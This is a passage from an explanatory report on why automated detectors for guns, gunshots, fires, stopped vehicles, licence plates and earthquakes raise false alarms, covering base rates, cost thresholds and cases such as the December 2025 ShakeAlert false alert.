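*Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026) tested a related check, in which a model must find the object a phrase describes among regions marked by a detector. In 30% of cases, the phrase belonged to another image, so the right response was to refuse. Asking the model a plain yes-or-no question raised overall accuracy from 60.6% to 84.1%, and setting a threshold on the model's probability of "yes" raised it to 87.7%. These gains support the basic idea of a second check, but no check was reliable on the study's harder stress set, and looking for an object is easier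 than judging whether two people are fighting.

A second model can also reject correct answers. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues had LLaVA list the objects in each image five times, and GPT-4o then judged whether the later lists supported the first. It caught 305 of 310 wrong answers but also rejected 633 of 690 correct ones, so rejecting everything would have worked almost as well. (LLaVA got only 78 of the 1,000 images entirely right in the main test, so this test must have used a looser definition of "correct".)

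All these checks are limited because the second model usually gets the same picture as the first, so brake lights that look like a fire to one may look like a fire to both. Checking several frames adds new information. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, passed a detector's fire and smoke reports through five filters in sequence and required confirmation over time. This cut the false-positive rate from 52% to 4% without a language model. Requiring confirmation delays the alarm, though, and is less likely to help when the misleading object stays in view, as a wall lamp does.

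### A gun outside the cameras' view

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then shot himself. Omnilert's gun detection was running at the school but raised no alarm. The company told Undark that the student had not brandished the gun in view of any "cameras running visual gun detection".

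This was a false negative of the whole system, but the image-recognition software had not misread anything. Lowering the alarm threshold could not have prevented the miss, because there was no score to compare with it. The phrase "cameras running visual gun detection" matters because a school can also have cameras that record a room without searching the footage for guns. The detector would then cover less than a map of the school's cameras suggests. Omnilert says it has since recommended switching detection on for all eligible cameras where feasible. That would close some gaps but would not reveal a gun in a bag or under a jacket. The shooter fired ten shots in 17 seconds, so even a correct alert at the first shot would have left almost no time to respond.

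Miss rates from image collections leave out events that do not appear in any image. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, says gun-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world.

### Misleading a fixed camera on purpose

The simplest way to spoof a camera is to stage a scene in front of it. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns", so replicas evidently set off its detector. An accurate detector doesn't solve this problem, because a good replica looks like a gun even to a person.

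Researchers have also known for years that specially designed patterns can make image-recognition models miss or misread objects. Cavasin and colleagues list this weakness among the risks of vision-language models, but they tested only ordinary footage. None of the error rates given here for fires, guns or crashes comes from a test with an attacker, so they do not show how the systems would perform against one. An attacker may find it easier to design a pattern for a fixed camera than for a moving one, because a fixed camera's view hardly changes. But changing light and the distance to the camera would make a pattern that works in a laboratory less reliable on a street.

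## Why can a good detector still produce mostly false alarms?

A good detector can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a detector recognises 99 of every 100 guns and wrongly flags one harmless scene in 1,000. If only one scene in 100,000 contains a gun, about 99% of its alarms will be false, even if it performs exactly as it did in its tests. It examines so many harmless scenes that a small error rate produces far more false alarms than there are guns to find.

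### One gun in 100,000 scenes

Precision, the share of alarms that are true, depends on the base rate (b) and on two properties of the detector. Sensitivity (s) is the share of real events that it reports. The false-positive rate (f) is the share of event-free scenes in which it reports an event anyway. True alarms therefore make up s × b of all scenes, and false ones f × (1 − b):

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

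Suppose one scene in 100,000 contains a gun, and a detector has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On average, 100,000 scenes produce 0.99 true alarms and about 100 false ones. The precision is 0.99 / 100.99, or just under 1%.

Better sensitivity hardly changes the share of alarms that are false. Even a detector that never missed a gun would raise about 100 false alarms for each true one. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall from about 0.1% to about 0.001%.

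The alarm is still very informative, because it raises the estimated chance of a gun in the scene from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100.

The number of false alarms grows with the number of scenes examined. If each of the 7,000 cameras in Baltimore County's schools checked one scene a minute, the software would examine about 10 million scenes a day. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce roughly 10,000 false positives daily. At the invented base rate, 100 of those 10 million scenes would contain a gun, which is surely far too many for a school district, so the real precision at this error rate would be well below 1%. Accuracy per image is therefore of little use to a buyer who does not also know how many images the system will examine.

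The same arithmetic applies to cameras that watch for wildfires. In Sandireddy's tests on the D-Fire images, the better detector wrongly flagged 1.4% of fire-free images when set to miss 5% of fires. Suppose a camera on a hill takes one picture a minute all year, and smoke is visible for a single hour. The detector would flag about 57 of the 60 pictures with smoke and more than 7,300 without it, so only about 0.8% of its alarms would be true. Ordinary hillside pictures are probably easier than D-Fire's, so a real camera might do considerably better, but its false-alarm rate would have to be more than 100 times lower for even half of its alarms to be true.

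### Adding a second check

Suppose a second check examines every alarm from the gun detector, keeping 98% of the true ones and rejecting 95% of the false ones. This leaves 0.97 of the 0.99 true alarms and 5 of the 100 false ones. Precision rises from about 1% to about 16%, but the whole system now misses 3% of guns instead of 1%. A third check of the same quality would raise precision to about 79% and the share of missed guns to about 5%.

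These gains depend on the checks being independent, meaning that whatever misled the detector does not make the second check more likely to fail. Suppose half of the 100 false alarms come from objects that fool both checks, such as replica guns. All 50 of those pass the second check, along with 5% of the other 50. That leaves 52.5 false alarms, and precision is below 2%.

### When is a 1% chance worth acting on?

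Whether an imprecise alarm deserves a response depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the event is real. A needless response costs C_false, and failing to respond to a real event costs C_miss. The expected cost of responding is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of ignoring the alarm is p × C_miss. Responding is the better choice when the second is larger, which gives a simple rule:

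respond if p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a person only has to look at a picture, a needless response might do 1 unit of harm, while missing a gun does 10,000. The threshold for responding is then about a 0.01% chance that the alarm is true, so an alarm with a 1% chance is well worth checking, even though 99 of every 100 such alarms are false.

Sending armed officers is different, because they may hurt or kill somebody who has done nothing. If the harm from a needless armed response is set at 1,000 units, the threshold rises to about 9%. The first detector's 1% does not justify sending them, though the 16% after a second check does. But if the harm is set at 2,000 units, the threshold is nearly 17%, so 16% is no longer enough and the officers should stay away until someone knows more. The confrontation at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County shows why the higher harm figure is plausible.

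C_miss should also include only the harm that a response could prevent. In the Antioch shooting, a response could have prevented very little harm even if the alert had come at the first shot. People have less reason to tolerate false alarms from a system that alerts too late to prevent harm.

Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson of the University of Virginia write in Salon that vendors or agencies often set the threshold quietly, although it determines when police action begins. They contrast this with medicine, where tests for infectious disease often openly accept more false positives to avoid missing contagious people. Professionals then investigate each case, which limits the harm from a false positive.

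### What counts as a false gunshot alert?

Auditors rarely measure a real system's precision directly, because nobody knows for certain what happened at each alert. Instead, they count the alerts that someone later confirmed. This distinction matters for gunshot detection systems such as ShotSpotter, made by the California company SoundThinking, which uses microphones to detect and locate suspected gunfire. The company's staff review the recordings before they alert the police, so the published figures cover only the alerts that passed this review.

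The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun-related crime for 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. The share rises to 10.9% if we exclude the more than 8,000 alerts for which police recorded no outcome. The digital-rights group EFF (2021) gave 9% as the share of this smaller total, which makes the system look slightly worse than it does in the data.

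The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* has newer figures. In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 unfounded (5%) because the noise came from something like firecrackers, and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). In the eight months the auditors sampled in 2022 and 2023, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%.

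An alert counted as confirmed if the police had evidence such as a weapon, shell casings, video, a victim, a witness or a 911 call. A real gunshot may produce none of this evidence, so precision in June could have been anywhere from 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, to 95%, if every one was a real shot. New York City Comptroller Brad Lander ignored this range in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025). He said that false positives sent police to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time, but his own auditors had found that only 5% of the June alerts were unfounded.

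SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. This goes too far, because an alert can't be evidence of its own accuracy and so doesn't help measure how often alerts are right. The company has a stronger case when it objects to treating every alert without physical evidence as false. Chicago's deputy inspector general, Deborah Witzburg, also said of her office's report, "It’s not about technological accuracy", according to EFF.

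The New York police also object that later investigation may confirm more shootings than the officers at the scene could. That is plausible, but the police don't collect the data that would show how many more. A panel that listened to a random sample of the recordings, without knowing what the police had found, could at least narrow the range.

### A score that rises with every false alarm

New York's contract with SoundThinking measures something else. It requires a score of at least 90%, which the auditors give as:

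score = alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

Every alert counts as a success in the score, whether or not anybody fired a gun. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, its sensors missed 25 shootings, and its review process wrongly dismissed another 5. The score was 105 / 135, or 78%. If the company had sent another 165 alerts, all of them false, the score would have risen to 270 / 300, or 90%.

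The score is also a poor measure of sensitivity. The highest monthly share of alerts confirmed as shootings that the auditors found was 20%. If that share applied to those 105 alerts, the system would have caught 21 of the 51 known shootings, or about 41%. From January to June 2023, the score was above 90% in all five boroughs, while the confirmed share of alerts was between 8% and 13%.

SoundThinking's New York contracts include performance standards and penalties, and the company calls claims that they don't "wholly incorrect." But the penalties apply to missed shootings, not to false alarms. The comptroller's office concluded that the contract encourages the company to report too much. This is a flaw in how the contract measures performance, and does not show that the company sent alerts it believed to be false.

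### Is the trip worth it?

The cost rule helps separate the disagreement about accuracy from the one about value. On the least favourable reading, only the 122 confirmed alerts in June were real. Even then, sending a patrol to every alert was worthwhile if missing a shooting is more than about seven times as bad as a needless trip, a ratio many people would readily accept.

However, people had also called 911 about 89 of the 122 shootings. Only 33 would have gone unreported without the microphones, about one for every 28 alerts. For the other 89, the benefit was a faster response. Patrols reached ShotSpotter alerts an average of 1 minute 38 seconds sooner than outdoor shootings reported by callers. The police say the real difference is larger, because people wait before they call.

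However, if one officer went to each alert, officers spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they did not confirm, or roughly 13 hours for each confirmed shooting that no caller had reported. The police replied that the officers were already on patrol and needed no overtime, in effect claiming that C_false is low. But C_false is low only when those officers have nothing more urgent to do.

A needless trip can also harm people who live nearby, and counting only officers' hours misses that harm. In Chicago, officers recorded at least one investigatory stop in 2.1% of responses to ShotSpotter alerts. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found another 1,366 stops that were potentially linked to ShotSpotter but did not match an alert by number. In many of the reports it sampled from these stops, officers referred to the general volume of alerts in the area instead of a particular one. If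 some of those alerts were false, they helped justify stopping people long after the original noise.

### Why motorway alerts are mostly true

England's motorways show that an automatic detector can have high precision in daily use. Some of them have no hard shoulder, so a broken-down car may stand in a lane with traffic behind it. National Highways, which runs the motorways, uses radar to detect stopped vehicles. Its staff test the system by comparing its alerts with 24 hours of camera footage from each stretch.

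The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) gives the latest results, from 25 stretches in 2025. The cameras showed 926 stopped vehicles, and the system detected 786 of them, or 85%. Only 5% of its alerts did not relate to a stopped vehicle, a figure the regulator calls the false discovery rate. Because this rate is a share of alerts, unlike the false-positive rate in the gun example, the precision was 95%.

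| System | What was counted | Share of alerts confirmed | What "not confirmed" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunshots, Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 alerts | 9.1% | Police recorded no evidence of a gun crime, or no outcome |
| Gunshots, New York, June 2023 | 940 alerts | 13% | Police found no evidence of a shooting, or judged the alert unfounded |
| Stopped vehicles, English motorways, 2025 | Alerts during 24 hours on each of 25 stretches | 95% | Camera footage showed no stopped vehicle |

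The last row differs from the others for at least two reasons. Stopped vehicles are common, averaging 37 per stretch in a day, so the base rate is much higher. The footage also shows clearly in nearly every case whether the alarm was correct, whereas a gunshot may leave nothing for an officer to find. The table therefore cannot show that radar is a better detector than a microphone.

The motorway system performed worse in 2022, when it detected only 67.5% of stopped vehicles, according to Highways Magazine's *Smart motorway failings 'simply unacceptable'* (2022). False detections were substantially above the permitted 15% in every region, according to RAC's *Safety on smart motorways needs to be addressed urgently in 2023*. National Highways then changed the software. The changes included filtering out repeated alerts from vehicles stopped in queues, as Highways Magazine's *Stopped vehicle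 detection hits target but 85% of testing data unusable* reports. In the next tests, detection rose to 89% and false alerts fell to 6%. Much of the data from those tests was unusable, so the 2025 figures are the better guide.

Misses are now the larger problem on these roads. In the 2025 tests, the system missed 140 stopped vehicles and gave only about 41 false alerts, assuming each detected stop produced one alert. A miss could be fatal for a driver stuck in a live lane, while a false alert mostly means that an operator checks a camera unnecessarily. Under the cost rule, National Highways could reasonably accept more false alerts to reduce misses, if changing the settings made that possible.

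### A correct reading of the wrong car

Licence plate readers photograph passing cars and compare the plates with a hot list of vehicles the police are looking for. In Roseville, California, about seven in ten alerts were wrong, according to Carscoops' *This California City’s AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026). The vendor, Flock Safety, blamed older hardware and the city's request to mount cameras higher and farther from traffic than usual. None of the wrong alerts led to a stop or an arrest, because officers must verify the plate first.

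In August and September 2025, Los Angeles police officers accepted 161 license plate alerts as correct matches and later found that the vehicles were not stolen, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. The software had read the plates correctly, but the information about the cars was wrong, so verifying the plates did not catch the errors and a sharper camera would not have helped.

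The cameras read 210.5 million plates in those two months. Dividing 161 by that total gives an error rate of less than one in a million, but most of those plates belonged to drivers whom the police had no reason to stop. Dividing by the number of alerts on which officers acted would be more useful, because it would give the chance that a driver the police pull over is innocent.

### Alarm fatigue and alarm overload

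People who have heard many false alarms may respond slowly to the next alarm, or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. False fire alarms had been frequent at a Seton Hall University dormitory in New Jersey, and many students had got used to ignoring them. In January 2000, a fire there killed three students and injured more than 50 other people. The case does not establish how many of the victims would have escaped unhurt if false alarms had been rarer.

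Alarm fatigue complicates the choice of a threshold. With Sandireddy's two fire detectors, cutting missed fires from 5% to 1% multiplied false positives by four for one and nearly five for the other. Each detector then reports 99% of fires instead of 95%, but this gain disappears if the extra false alarms make the person responding overlook just over 4% more of the real ones. The cost rule treats each alarm separately, so it omits this effect unless C_false includes the harm a false alarm does to the response to later alarms.

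Police in Oakland, California, keep plate-reader alerts for stolen plates and stolen vehicles switched off because they lack the staff to respond to them, according to a police report in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The cameras made about 639 million plate reads in 2025 and raised 1,099,837 alerts, or roughly two a minute. More than 620,000 were for stolen plates. The Hungarian news site Origo wrote that the readers produce so many false alerts that officers ignore them, but the original report does not give false alerts as the reason for switching alerts off.

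Many of the alerts may have been true but repetitive. One stolen car can set off a new alert at every camera it passes, for days or weeks, and a critic of the system put the number of cars actually stolen at about 3,000, according to Carscoops' *Oakland Police Got So Many Stolen Car Flock Alerts* (2026). Better precision would not fix this overload. Merging the repeated alerts for each car would help more, just as filtering helped with queues on the English motorways.

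When a whole category of alerts is switched off, even the true ones get no immediate response. But the department chose openly which types of crime to exclude, and it still acts on alerts for vehicles linked to felonies, sometimes with a helicopter. That is easier to defend than leaving every alert on and letting tired officers decide which to ignore. Flock is working on a feature that would send the stolen-car alerts only during quieter hours.

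## How do false readings lead to public warnings and evacuations?

On the morning of 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned people in Nevada and California of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake that did not happen. Phones as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area received the warning. ShakeAlert needs several stations to register shaking at about the same time, but this requirement did not prevent the false warning because three of the five stations involved had the same kind of communications fault. False warnings have also led people to leave their homes, although in the cases with a known cause, the cause was a human mistake or a siren problem, not a false measurement.

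### The warning of 4 December

The software placed the earthquake 14 miles east of Carson City, Nevada. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025), an automatic log, records the first message at 8:07 a.m. That message forecast moderate shaking in Carson City about 7 seconds later, and light shaking in Reno after 12 seconds and in South Lake Tahoe after 15. The alert went out through Wireless Emergency Alerts, the federal system that also carries Amber Alerts about abducted children, and through MyShake, an app developed at the University of California, Berkeley.

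The forecast for Sacramento, 116 miles from the supposed epicentre, was only for weak shaking, and the Bay Area is even farther away. The federal system is meant to reach areas where ShakeAlert expects at least light shaking. MyShake and Android phones also alert people who can expect weak shaking, according to Cal OES's *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026). This lower threshold probably explains much of the alert's reach, although the Los Angeles Times' *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in California, Nevada* (2025) reported that both kinds of alert sounded across the region.

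USGS was still waiting for the phone companies to count the recipients when its chief ShakeAlert scientist, Jeff McGuire, spoke to reporters. A real magnitude 5.2 earthquake near Julian, in southern California, led to about 690,000 MyShake alerts and 6.8 million Android alerts in April 2025, which gives an idea of the possible scale.

USGS staff are on watch around the clock, but they checked the data only after the alert had gone out, McGuire explained in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). They found no earthquake, and the entry disappeared from the USGS website within moments. The public cancellation took roughly an hour, according to FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen*. According to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*, at least one television station reported the earthquake,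 and the MyShake team made a statement at 9:55 a.m.

### Five bad readings

According to USGS's preliminary explanation, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (13 January 2026), the processing centre wrongly interpreted data from five seismometers near the state border as an earthquake. Three stations produced false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres malfunctioned. At a fourth, the seismometer malfunctioned. The fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise.

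All five count as sensor faults here because there is no sign of an attacker. USGS also says that noise often triggers urban stations but is rarely strong enough to matter.

In an earlier account, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, Graff (2025) reported that Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said a faulty power system at one station had played a role. Angie Lux, a Berkeley scientist who works on ShakeAlert, said the malfunctioning station had caused data transmission problems. This would fit the January account if the power fault disrupted a link that other stations also used, but USGS does not confirm that.

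Lux also said the software should have discarded the bad data. USGS acknowledged that its safeguards had "proved insufficient" and promised changes to how the software recognises and processes false triggers. It does not appear to have published a fuller account since, so it is unclear which changes are now in use.

Five members of Congress had asked USGS in December why several stations would report shaking when none occurred, and what safeguards it had (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). They got a reasonable answer to the first question in the January statement, but little detail on the second. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, linked the error to federal staff and budget cuts, while the Interior Department called the cause "purely technical". A technical cause doesn't rule out poor maintenance, but neither side has published evidence about whether the cuts contributed.

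### Why requiring four stations failed

An earlier version of ShakeAlert's main seismic program needed at least four stations with at least 0.2 seconds of data each, according to *Quantifying the Value of Real-time Geodetic Constraints for Earthquake Early Warning* (2019). McGuire also gave a minimum of four stations, about 20 km apart. A passing lorry can shake one station but is unlikely to shake another 20 km away at the same moment.

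Like a second check on a gun alarm, this rule is only as strong as the errors are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four stations independently gives a false reading at 1 moment in 1,000. The chance that all four are wrong at once is:

(1/1,000)⁴ = 1 in 1,000,000,000,000

Now suppose three of the stations send their data over the same link. The link fails at 1 moment in 10,000, and when it does, it corrupts all three readings. A false alert then requires only the link failure and one more bad reading:

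1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000,000

If the software compared the readings once a second, independent errors would coincide about once in 32,000 years, while the shared link would cause a false alert about every 116 days. The link makes the coincidence about 100,000 times more likely, even though it is more reliable than any of the stations. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one fault makes several supposedly independent sensors wrong at the same time.

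ShakeAlert's actual record is much better than one false alert every 116 days. Lux said December's alert was its first for an earthquake that had not happened, after 170 alerts for real earthquakes since 2019. That gives a precision of 170/171, or 99.4%, if every alert for a real earthquake counts as true. The system also has filters that the example leaves out.

On 4 December, the communications fault produced three of the four readings that the rule required. Either the broken seismometer or the noise in the built-up area could have produced the fourth. Raising the minimum to five would probably not have prevented the alert, because the software used five stations. If the software had counted the three stations with bad communications as one source, it would have had only three sources, one too few for an alert.

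That stricter count would delay some real warnings. If an earthquake started near those three stations, their readings would be correct, but the software would still have to wait for readings from other stations. An earthquake's first waves travel at very roughly 6 km a second, so waiting for a station 20 km farther away could take about three seconds. That is nearly half of the warning time forecast for Carson City.

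After the false alert, the operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations. This removed the immediate risk of another false alert, but those stations help detect real earthquakes on the eastern side of the Sierra Nevada. Disconnecting stations near the state border also moves the edge of the network closer to California. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that ShakeAlert previously produced no estimate for four earthquakes of at least magnitude 4.5, all at the edge of the network or alerting area.

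It would also be impractical to switch the system off whenever a station has a fault. Cal OES writes that about 30% of its stations need maintenance each month, for anything from a software update to a severed cable. It is connecting many stations to the state's microwave network, partly to add a second route for their data. A second route helps when the first stops delivering data, but is less useful when the first delivers false readings that the software does not detect. It can also become another shared point of failure if too many stations depend on it.

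### Seconds for an earthquake, hours for a tsunami

The staff on watch soon recognised the December alert as false, but not in time to approve or reject it before it went out. In a real earthquake with the same forecast, a 10-second check of the readings would have delayed the warning until 3 seconds after the damaging waves reached Carson City. The check would have cut the warning time from 12 seconds to 2 in Reno and from 15 to 5 in South Lake Tahoe.

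The forecast arrival times imply that the waves travel at about 3.6 km a second, so each second of review adds about 3.6 km to the radius of the area that gets no warning. People closest to the epicentre, where the shaking is usually strongest, lose their warning first.

Tsunami warnings often allow much more time. After a magnitude 7.4 earthquake off Alaska's Aleutian Islands one Sunday evening, Washington State's emergency agency set off sirens along the state's whole coast. The National Weather Service had issued a tsunami warning for the area near the earthquake but never for Washington. An agency spokesperson said staff "activated the sirens before fully understanding the warning" (Goldstein-Street, *WA Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren*).

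In state modelling of a much larger Alaskan earthquake, the first waves reached Washington's outer coast after 3.5 to 4 hours, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA reviews tsunami siren procedures after false alarm from Alaska earthquake*. The staff had time to reread the warning or call the people who had issued it, but they apparently acted with an urgency better suited to an earthquake alert.

### Real earthquakes and warnings that reach too far

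A warning can be false for one city and true for another. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026), which covers a 2025 earthquake in Turkey, divides the region into cells about 20 km across and compares the alerts in each with the shaking there. Besides false positives and false negatives, the study counts late alerts, which arrive after the stronger shaking has begun. It then calculates:

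true positive rate = cells alerted in time / (cells alerted in time + cells alerted late + cells missed)

If 100 cells should have been alerted, and 70 were alerted in time, 20 late and 10 not at all, the success rate is 70%. A late alert counts as a failure even if the software's analysis of the earthquake was exactly right. By this method, every cell that received the December alert was a false positive, because there was no shaking anywhere.

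In June 2026, a real magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, triggered an alert in Reno, more than 180 miles away. The first magnitude estimate was too high, which widened the warning area, according to *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026). More than a million people received alerts, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people*. ShakeAlert made a larger error in 2021, when it estimated a magnitude 4.7 earthquake near Lake Tahoe at magnitude 6. Scientists partly blamed the earthquake's position at the edge of the network.

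The estimate can also be too low. When a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino, California, the first estimate came 15 seconds after it began and was magnitude 5.6, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*. One station had triggered falsely, but by luck its reading helped keep the estimated location accurate, so discarding every suspicious reading would not always have improved the result.

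Rowe said after the June alert that she would rather receive a warning and feel nothing than miss an earthquake that mattered. This is sensible under the cost rule for imprecise alarms, as long as a false alert only sends people under a table for a few seconds. Cal OES also wants earthquake alerts to shut valves, cut power to control panels and prompt air traffic controllers to ground aircraft. A false alert like December's would then be more disruptive, so phones and airports may need different alert thresholds.

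Some false earthquake reports never trigger phone alerts. In March 2026, automatic USGS reports listed several nonexistent earthquakes in northern California with magnitudes between 3.2 and 3.8, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). MyShake sends alerts only from magnitude 4.5, which is probably why phones received none. myMotherLode's *No Earthquake After All Near Hetch Hetchy* reported that USGS software mistook waves from a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in Russia for a small earthquake near California's Hetch Hetchy Reservoir. The instruments had measured real ground motion correctly, so repairing or replacing them would not have prevented the error.

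### Sirens that emptied towns

The ShakeAlert message instructed people to drop, cover and hold on rather than evacuate. Dam sirens are a signal to evacuate, and several have caused evacuations when the dam posed no danger.

In July 2020, many residents of Carnation, Washington, downriver from the Tolt Dam, headed for higher ground after a worker accidentally set off the siren. It took about an hour to clear up the mistake, according to KING 5's *Carnation residents head to higher ground after Tolt River Dam false alarm*. Living Snoqualmie's *False Alarm* reported that the departures caused a traffic bottleneck and that fire crews drove around announcing over loudspeakers that the alarm was false.

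Carnation's siren sounded another false alarm on 27 March 2024. The cause was an employee of the siren's vendor who failed to follow procedures during remote work, according to KING 5's *Officials reveal cause of latest Tolt River Dam emergency system false alarm*. The all-clear came after 20 minutes. By then Candice Hazjan had gathered her dogs, her cat and her brother's ashes, she said in KING 5's *Carnation residents frustrated after another false alarm from Tolt River Dam*.

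Equipment has also failed without such an obvious human error. In January 2000, the siren for the Casitas Dam in California malfunctioned during a test and sounded an evacuation warning in western Ventura. Hundreds of people ran to their cars and caused a traffic jam, police said in the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch Triggers False Alarm About Dam*. Near the Baker River dams in Washington, a false siren sent people from several communities "for the hills", one resident told MyNorthwest. The utility confirmed that the dam was safe. KUOW's *Dam siren blares false alarm to Skagit Valley town* describes a siren failure on the same river, after which the county quickly told residents that the dams were not failing and not to evacuate.

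None of these accounts traces the alarm to a false water-level reading. The Baker River utility was still investigating its equipment, so a faulty sensor there is possible. False sensor readings do empty single buildings, for example when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector, but it is hard to find a confirmed case in which a bad flood, gas or tsunami sensor caused a whole town to evacuate. There is therefore much better evidence that false measurements lead to public warnings than that they lead to mass evacuations.

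No AI system is known to have ordered any of these evacuations either. The AI Incident Database lists the ShakeAlert error as *Incident 1303*, but that alert contained no instruction to evacuate.

### Messages sent by mistake

Other false warnings come from errors in when or where a message is sent, which better sensors would not prevent. In October 2023, a MyShake earthquake drill woke Californians at 3:19 a.m. because somebody had set it for 10:19 a.m. Greenwich time instead of Pacific time. In January 2025, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning meant for people near one wildfire to phones across the county.

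The best evidence on how people respond to such messages comes from Connecticut. On 1 February 2005, an emergency employee entered the wrong code before a planned test, and television and radio stations broadcast an order to evacuate the entire state. Officials took more than an hour to issue clarifications. A later survey found that 11% of residents received the warning while it was on air. Of these, 63% said they were little or not at all concerned, and only 1% tried to leave the state, or about one in 900 of all residents. People most often changed the channel to see whether other stations confirmed the emergency. Others looked outside or asked their neighbours.

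People who stayed in Connecticut said the broadcast named no specific threat, specified no area smaller than the whole state, and came without any visible sign of an emergency. In Carnation, the siren meant that one specific dam had failed, residents knew the water would reach their town, and they could see their neighbours driving away. These differences may explain why so many people evacuated in Carnation and so few did in Connecticut. A false warning is probably most disruptive when it identifies a clear threat and gives a clear instruction, as a good warning does.

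### What a needless evacuation costs

The reported harms are mostly lost time, traffic jams and fear. In Ilwaco, on the Washington coast, city council member Matt Lessnau heard of gridlock and minor collisions after the false tsunami siren. He said the mistake had put lives at risk, which is plausible because frightened people were driving at night. Pacific County also said the sirens made it hard to gather information, because there was no real event to describe.

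None of these reports estimates the cost of an evacuation, but invented numbers can show the scale. If 2,000 people each lose an hour worth $30, a false alarm costs $60,000. If evacuating before a real dam failure would save 100 lives, valued at $10 million each, the benefit is $1 billion. Under the cost rule, evacuation is then justified whenever the chance of a real failure is above about 1 in 17,000. Including the risk of crashes would raise that threshold, but it would probably still make sense for people in the path of the water to leave before the alarm is confirmed.

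The December earthquake alert seems to have disrupted most people much less. *Erroneous earthquake warning triggers alerts across California* (BNO News, 2025) reports that one person wrote on the USGS account that they had been cooking, turned off the stove and waited a couple of minutes, and were glad to have had the alert. The comment shows that at least one person did something useful, but people who ignored the alert or panicked may have been less likely to write to USGS.

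### Do people stop trusting the warnings?

After the tsunami siren, Lessnau worried that residents would not believe the next one. In Carnation, a resident asked how anyone could tell a false alarm from a malfunction or a real failure that officials were not explaining properly. These fears are reasonable, and the Seton Hall dormitory fire shows how dangerous it can be when people get used to ignoring alarms. But both people spoke just after a false alarm, and we cannot tell from their statements what residents will do months or years later.

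Carnation's history is some evidence against a rapid loss of trust. The town's old siren system produced six false alarms in six years, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Carnation evacuated by another false alarm from Tolt River Dam*, yet many people still left when the siren sounded in March 2024. FOX 13 Seattle writes that everyone evacuated, but KING 5's more cautious "many" is easier to believe. Nobody seems to have counted the people who stayed home. If their number grew with each false alarm, trust could have fallen considerably even though the roads still looked full.

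MyShake had about 4 million downloads at the time of the December alert and over 4.4 million by August 2026, so the false alert evidently did not stop people from installing the app. But downloads don't show how many users deleted it or turned off its alerts, and some of the growth probably came from people who had just felt a real earthquake. About 60,000 downloads are associated with the earthquake near Julian alone.

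A better test would compare how people responded to the next real alert in places that had and had not received the false one. Two earthquakes near Susanville, in north-eastern California, offered a chance to make this comparison on 28 and 30 December 2025, less than four weeks after the false alert. For the two earthquakes together, MyShake sent about 15,000 alerts and Android phones received about 152,000. Cal OES reports how many alerts went out, but not how many people took cover.

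## Does a human check stop a false alarm?

A human check can reject a false alarm without stopping the response. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, three reviewers cancelled a gun alert within about two minutes, but police arrived 17 minutes later and handcuffed a student at gunpoint. Seven weeks later, at a school in Florida, the human check failed to reject a false alert triggered by a clarinet, and the school went into lockdown.

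### From a cancelled alert to handcuffs

The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time on 20 October 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's gun-detection software issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a school-safety specialist from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
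| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

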